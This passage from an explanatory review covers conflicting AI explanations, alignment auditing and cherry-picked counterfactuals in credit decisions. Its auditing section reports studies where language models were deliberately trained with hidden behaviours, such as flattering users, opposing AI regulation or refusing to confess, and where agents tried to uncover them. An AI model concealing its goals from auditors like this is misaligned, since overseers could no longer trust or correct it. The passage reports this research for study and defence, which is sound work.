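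Both results could be right, since Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method constant and Mahale changed it. Some of the conflict comes from masking, this time inside the network, where a researcher who switches off a component has to replace its value with something else, such as zero, an average or its value on another prompt. In Mahale's study, the choice of replacement had by far the largest effect on circuit size. The choice of metric had the largest effect on the final statement, but 59% of pairs still conflicted when the metric was held constant.

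Instability can also grow from one step of a sequence to the next. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies widely across inputs. Fast approximations of that effect add more noise, and combining the noisy scores into a circuit makes the circuit fragile.

Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes Nanda and colleagues' view that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it helps with practical tasks. This seems fair if someone only wants to change one behaviour and can check the result. But the paper argues that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the test and then fail at the real goal. *The Dead Salmons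 of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends showing all the explanations that fit, instead of an arbitrary one, and choosing tests that can distinguish between them.

### Auditing with several tools

Auditors look for goals or habits that a language model doesn't reveal when asked. In a 2025 exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who weren't told what it was tried to find it with auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Four teams are too few to show which tools led to success, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the objective.

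AI agents can repeat an audit as often as needed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that can chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one case, it used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then checked that hypothesis. As in the circuit-tracing work, a description came first and a test followed.

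Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much each tool helps. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
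|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Without the helper model, they did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent often failed to use them. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on one of the easier types of model, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

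Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder revealed features related to regulation, which the agent then asked about. Two of the tools with a helper model did better, with 15 of 16.

An extra tool can also make an audit worse. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. With the summaries of earlier conversations, the agent found one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found another, a hidden concern for animal welfare, in 37 runs instead of 60, because it relied on the summaries and explored less.

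Sheshadri and colleagues never gave the agent several extra tools at once, so their results don't directly show whether more tools help, but they do suggest that separate audits might work better than one agent with every tool. For these two behaviours, the agent succeeded in 60% of runs with chat alone and 61% with chat and summaries. Pooling the guesses from one run of each kind would succeed at least 79% of the time, since a right guess from either is enough. A fair comparison would be with two runs that use the same tools, since they also produce twice as many guesses as one run.

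Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, compared interpretability tools with reading the conversation. An agent saw a model's response and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to predict whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. This is Hase and Bansal's counterfactual simulation test, with an AI agent in place of the students. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder. None of these agents predicted better than one that only read the conversation.

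The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Both were usually visible in the conversation anyway. The behaviours were also fairly simple, so the tools might do better on sophisticated deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes getting large gains for agents from such tools as an open challenge. For now, Karvonen and colleagues regard causal claims based on these tools as suggestive at most, and recommend checking them by changing the prompt or the activations and running the model again.

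## What should someone do when explanations conflict?

The first step is to find out why the explanations differ, since many conflicts come from settings that are easy to check. In practice, people tend to pick the method they trust more. A company that has to justify a decision to a customer may instead pick whichever explanation suits it.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of COMPAS explanations and asked which one they would rely on if the two conflicted. (The paper gives the number of participants as 24 in its introduction and 25 in its description of the study.) Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it was an option, and gradient times input in only 7%. In 38% of all disagreements, they answered "it depends" instead of choosing an explanation.

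The most common type of reason (33%) was that one method was better in general, for example because it had a stronger theory or a more recent paper. Another 32% of the reasons were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

These are weak reasons. Gradient methods also work on tabular data if the model is a neural network, as it was here. People who rely on intuition favour unsurprising explanations, but a surprise may be the first sign of a fault in the model. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race. This could point to bias in the data, which anyone who rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed.

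Some of the "it depends" answers were more sensible. One participant said the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the person with a baseline or understand the model's behaviour close to the input. The prompts did not include the explanation's purpose, so participants could not apply this test.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they handled conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who said they had met the problem, seven used rules of thumb, such as choosing whichever package had good documentation, five had no way to resolve conflicts, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The widely quoted figure of 86% combines the first two groups, 12 of the 14 people. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from about 57% to 98%.

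### Picking the convenient explanation

A bank that has refused a loan might have a reason to choose a misleading explanation, whereas a data scientist debugging a model does not. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways to get such an explanation without changing the model or the data. The bank can switch to another explainer, change the explainer's settings, or rerun a method that involves randomness until it gives a result the bank finds acceptable. The explanation the customer receives is still technically correct, so checking it against the model would not reveal that the bank had selected it.

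The explanations to choose from can differ widely. For one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset, one counterfactual algorithm changed only whether the person had a bank account, and another changed only the figure for other investments. A third changed all 14 attributes, including the applicant's sex.

The counterfactual generator DiCE lets users choose which features it may change. If a bank excludes sex and age, the counterfactuals will never reveal discrimination by sex or age. Excluding them is reasonable when the purpose is advice, because applicants can't change their age to get a loan. It misleads people only if the bank also presents the results as evidence of fairness.

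Goethals and colleagues suggest that companies might select explanations to avoid liability, promote their beliefs or make money. An employer could tell rejected applicants that knowing Python would have got them an interview, and show them an advertisement for a Python course. A lender could discriminate through the explanations alone, by suggesting easy changes to the customers it wants and nearly impossible ones to the rest. These scenarios are imagined, so they show that such selection is possible but not how often it happens.

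### What an outside auditor can detect

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking in terms of a ranking. The provider (the party giving the explanation) specifies which models and explainers it uses and how it ranks the resulting counterfactuals. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so an honest mistake also counts, and it assumes that the ranking rule is sound.

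In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The bank ranks counterfactuals by how few features they change. The top one changes two, raising her income to €28,000 and changing her gender to male. The bank would rather report one that keeps her gender the same but changes three features, giving her an income of €26,000, a permanent job and one more year of age. Reporting that one would be cherry-picking, because the bank's own rule ranks it lower.

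But the bank could look at the options first and then announce a different rule, such as choosing the counterfactual with the smallest overall distance from the applicant. With the features rescaled, the three-feature counterfactual has a distance of 1.025 and the one that changes gender 1.044, so this standard rule ranks the bank's preferred explanation first.

Hinns and colleagues then tested what an auditor could detect with different levels of access. They used the Adult dataset of personal details and incomes, and simulated a provider that withheld any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

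With the full code and random seeds, the auditor could rerun the stated procedure. When the stated rule was distance, checking ten people was enough to reveal better counterfactuals that the provider had withheld. When the rule was the number of changes, the auditor found nothing wrong among the first ten people, but a better counterfactual existed for eight of the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten people at random would miss the problem 43% of the time ($0.92^{10} \approx 0.43$) and would need to check 36 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

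Without the seeds, the auditor has to judge whether the explanations look worse than they should. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could change every feature with runs that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted runs needed fewer changes on average, which would normally count as better. Withholding explanations often affected quality scores less than ordinary variation between runs did, so the scores were of little use for detecting it.

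An auditor who has only a model's explanations can detect almost nothing unless those explanations contradict what the provider says about the model. Suppose a bank says its model is linear, but according to its counterfactuals, women would get a favorable decision by earning more than €50,000 and men by earning less. A linear model can't produce that pattern, because a higher income must move everyone's score in the same direction.

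At every level of access, finding one better counterfactual proves cherry-picking, but even many successful reruns can't prove that the provider withheld nothing, because it may have tried other methods or seeds without mentioning them.

An auditor who can run the model can test its use of gender more directly by changing the recorded gender of many applicants and seeing whether the decisions change. This test does not rely on the provider's explanations, but it would not reveal discrimination through proxies, such as an occupation held mostly by women.

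Since detection is so difficult, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting providers' choice of explanations. Providers would commit to a ranking rule, a set of random seeds and a computing budget before seeing any explanations, and each industry would agree on common standards. Goethals and colleagues want governments to set such standards with input from the people affected. Until then, they would require companies to disclose their explainers and settings.

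### Five checks

Bove and colleagues describe several responses to conflicting explanations: hiding the conflict, showing it to users, merging the explanations, or training a new model on which the explainers agree. None of these requires anyone to find out what caused the conflict. The July 2026 reporting checklist from Sarpong and Commey includes a short protocol for that, which supplies all but the fourth of these steps:

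1. **Compare the outputs and features.** Make sure that both methods explain the same number, such as the approval score, and divide the input into the same features. Look at how each tool displays its results too, because some drop the signs or rescale the values.
2. **Compare the baselines and masking.** If they differ, rerun one method with the other's settings where possible.
3. **Measure the sampling noise.** Rerun each method several times, and compare the results with a run that uses many more samples.
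4. **Test the disputed feature directly.** Change it, run the original model, and repeat the test with other important features changed as well.
5. **Report what is left.** Record the settings, the results of the tests and anything that remains unexplained.

Sarpong and Commey call a disagreement substantive only if it survives the first three steps. Their protocol does not include direct testing, although the full checklist asks for at least one measure of faithfulness. Direct testing is worth adding because two methods can agree after the first three steps and still mislead someone about what would happen if a feature changed.

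### A loan refusal with two signs for income

Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's income $x$, in units of \$10,000, and a feature $n$ that is 1 if the applicant started their job in the past year and 0 otherwise:

$$f(x, n) = 40 + 4x - 6xn .$$

The lender approves scores of 50 or above. Each extra \$10,000 of income adds 4 points for someone in an established job but takes away 2 points for someone in a new one. The model might have learned this from fraudulent applications that combined a new job with a high stated income.

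An applicant with a new job and an income of \$60,000 scores 28, so the lender refuses the loan. SHAP assigns +2 to income and −30 to the new job. Integrated Gradients assigns −4 to income and 0 to the new job.

Both methods explain the approval score and treat income and the new job as separate features, so the conflict doesn't come from a difference in outputs or features. If one tool had explained the probability of default instead, a positive number from that tool would have counted against the applicant, and the opposite signs might have meant the same thing.

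SHAP and Integrated Gradients use different baselines here. SHAP fills in missing features from a sample of 100 approved applicants with an average income of \$40,000. All of them have established jobs, because nobody in a new job can reach 50 points with this formula. Integrated Gradients starts from a refused applicant who earned \$40,000 and had a new job. It can't attribute anything to the new job, because the applicant being explained has one too.

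If we rerun Integrated Gradients from an approved applicant who earned \$40,000 in an established job, the slope for income falls steadily from 4 to −2 along the path. The slope averages 1, so income's attribution is $2 \times 1 = +2$. The new job gets −30. These values match SHAP's, so the different baselines caused the whole conflict.

*Sampling noise.* With this background sample, the SHAP value for income is 6 minus the sample's average income. If incomes among approved applicants have a standard deviation of \$10,000, 95% of runs with 100 records will give a value between about +1.8 and +2.2. That is far too little variation to explain a gap of 6 points. Integrated Gradients doesn't use random sampling.

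The methods now agree that income counted in the applicant's favour. This doesn't show that a pay rise would help, though the applicant might conclude that it would.

*Direct test.* Running the model with each combination of the two incomes and the two job types gives these scores:

| Income | New job | Established job |
|---|---|---|
| \$40,000 | 32 | 56 |
| \$60,000 | 28 | 64 |

The higher income lowers the score by 4 points in a new job and raises it by 8 in an established one. SHAP's +2 is the average of these two effects, and the original −4 from Integrated Gradients is the effect in a new job. A pay rise to \$70,000 would lower this applicant's score to 26, while an established job at the current income of \$60,000 would raise it to 64, enough to get the loan.

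The lender can now say that the applicant's new job led to the refusal, and that the model counts a higher income against people in new jobs. The lender would need repayment records, not just these tests, to find out whether high earners in new jobs really default more often. The report should also mention that the model refuses everyone in a new job, because the lender may not know this.

With a real model, nobody knows in advance which other feature reverses the effect of income. Testing income together with each of ten other features, one at a time, takes 22 runs: one with the original input, one with only income changed, ten with only one other feature changed, and ten with income and one other feature changed. This would miss effects that depend on three or more features, and some of the altered applicants may be unrealistic, but 22 runs is little enough work to be worth doing when a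 decision is disputed.

### Which design suits which purpose

A conflict can also be a sign that someone chose the wrong way to combine the methods. The choice depends on who will use the explanation and what they want to know.

| Design | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Single method | The question is clear and one method answers it | Readers may not know what it leaves out |
| Side-by-side display | Readers can trace a difference to a particular setting | Conflicts confuse other readers |
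| Merged result | The methods estimate the same thing, with partly independent errors | It hides conflicts that reflect something real |
| Chain | A direct explanation is too slow to compute or too long to read | Early errors carry through to the end |

For debugging, a side-by-side display is usually the best choice, because the developer can vary one setting at a time. Adding a gradient to a display that already includes Integrated Gradients takes almost no extra computation. A gradient needs one pass through the network and back, while Integrated Gradients needs one for each step along its path, which is 200 in an example from Sarpong and Commey. A developer with thousands of predictions to inspect may need a chain that condenses the attributions into clusters or rules, and should test the clusters or rules on the original model.

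In an audit, the auditor should fix the explanation method and its settings in advance, so that the company cannot choose them after seeing the results, and test the important findings directly on the model. Merging explanations is a poor choice here because the weights give the company one more thing to adjust. The auditor should also record enough for someone else to repeat the work. Sarpong and Commey give a short example of such a record for a credit model. They list the output, the 14 features, the 1,000 reference records and the type of masking, and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. Their checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard.

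A person who has been refused a loan usually needs one counterfactual that the lender has confirmed by running the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a SHAP list of the top 100 features with a statement that an extra \$200 of income would have been enough. The lender should suggest only changes that the person can make. Such a counterfactual can't show whether the model discriminates, so the applicant also needs an audit that tests for discrimination.

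Martens and colleagues also distinguish why the system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. Every explainer in a combination addresses the first question, so an applicant who follows its advice may raise their score without becoming more likely to repay.

Computing costs add up when a company explains every decision. Martens and colleagues give the example of a card company that explains 100 million transactions a day, including all the legitimate ones, at one cent each. This costs \$1 million a day for explanations that customers don't want, and a second explainer at the same price would double the cost. The company would spend less if it explained only the transactions it blocks and saved the five checks for disputed decisions.

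Each additional explanation also reveals more about the model and its data. A counterfactual can show the income at which a bank approves loans, and fraudsters can learn what to avoid from detailed reasons for flagging a payment. This is another reason to give a customer one explanation and an auditor several.

### Using an interpretable model instead

If the explanations of a model keep conflicting, it may be better to use a model that people can read. Goethals and colleagues argue that such models deserve more attention in high-stakes decisions because explanations of other models are easy to manipulate. In the loan example, anyone who could read the formula would see that income counts against people in new jobs, without running SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Linear scorecards, which people can read, have long been standard in retail banking, although Hinns and colleagues point out that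 this is mostly custom and not a legal requirement.

A readable model doesn't prevent every conflict between explanations. The loan formula fits on one line, yet two attribution methods gave income opposite signs. A simple rule can also have several valid counterfactuals, so a lender could choose which one to report. But because the rule is simple, an applicant or auditor who has it can work out the others.

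Readable models can also be less accurate. Hinns and colleagues describe a rule that approves one gender only above an income of €50,000 and the other only at or below it. Logistic regression gets about half of such cases right, no better than guessing. But a decision tree with three splits would represent the rule exactly, so switching to a different kind of readable model may solve the problem. This is much harder for photographs, where each input is a pixel and few models are both accurate and short enough to read. A scorecard can also be unclear because its inputs are, for example if one is a credit score from another company's secret model.

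A lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a scorecard instead of a complex model if it trains both and compares them on the same past applicants. If the scorecard makes almost as few mistakes, the lender has little reason to keep the complex model and the work of explaining it. If the scorecard makes many more, the people harmed by choosing it for its clearer explanation will include applicants whom it refuses but who would have repaid their loans.
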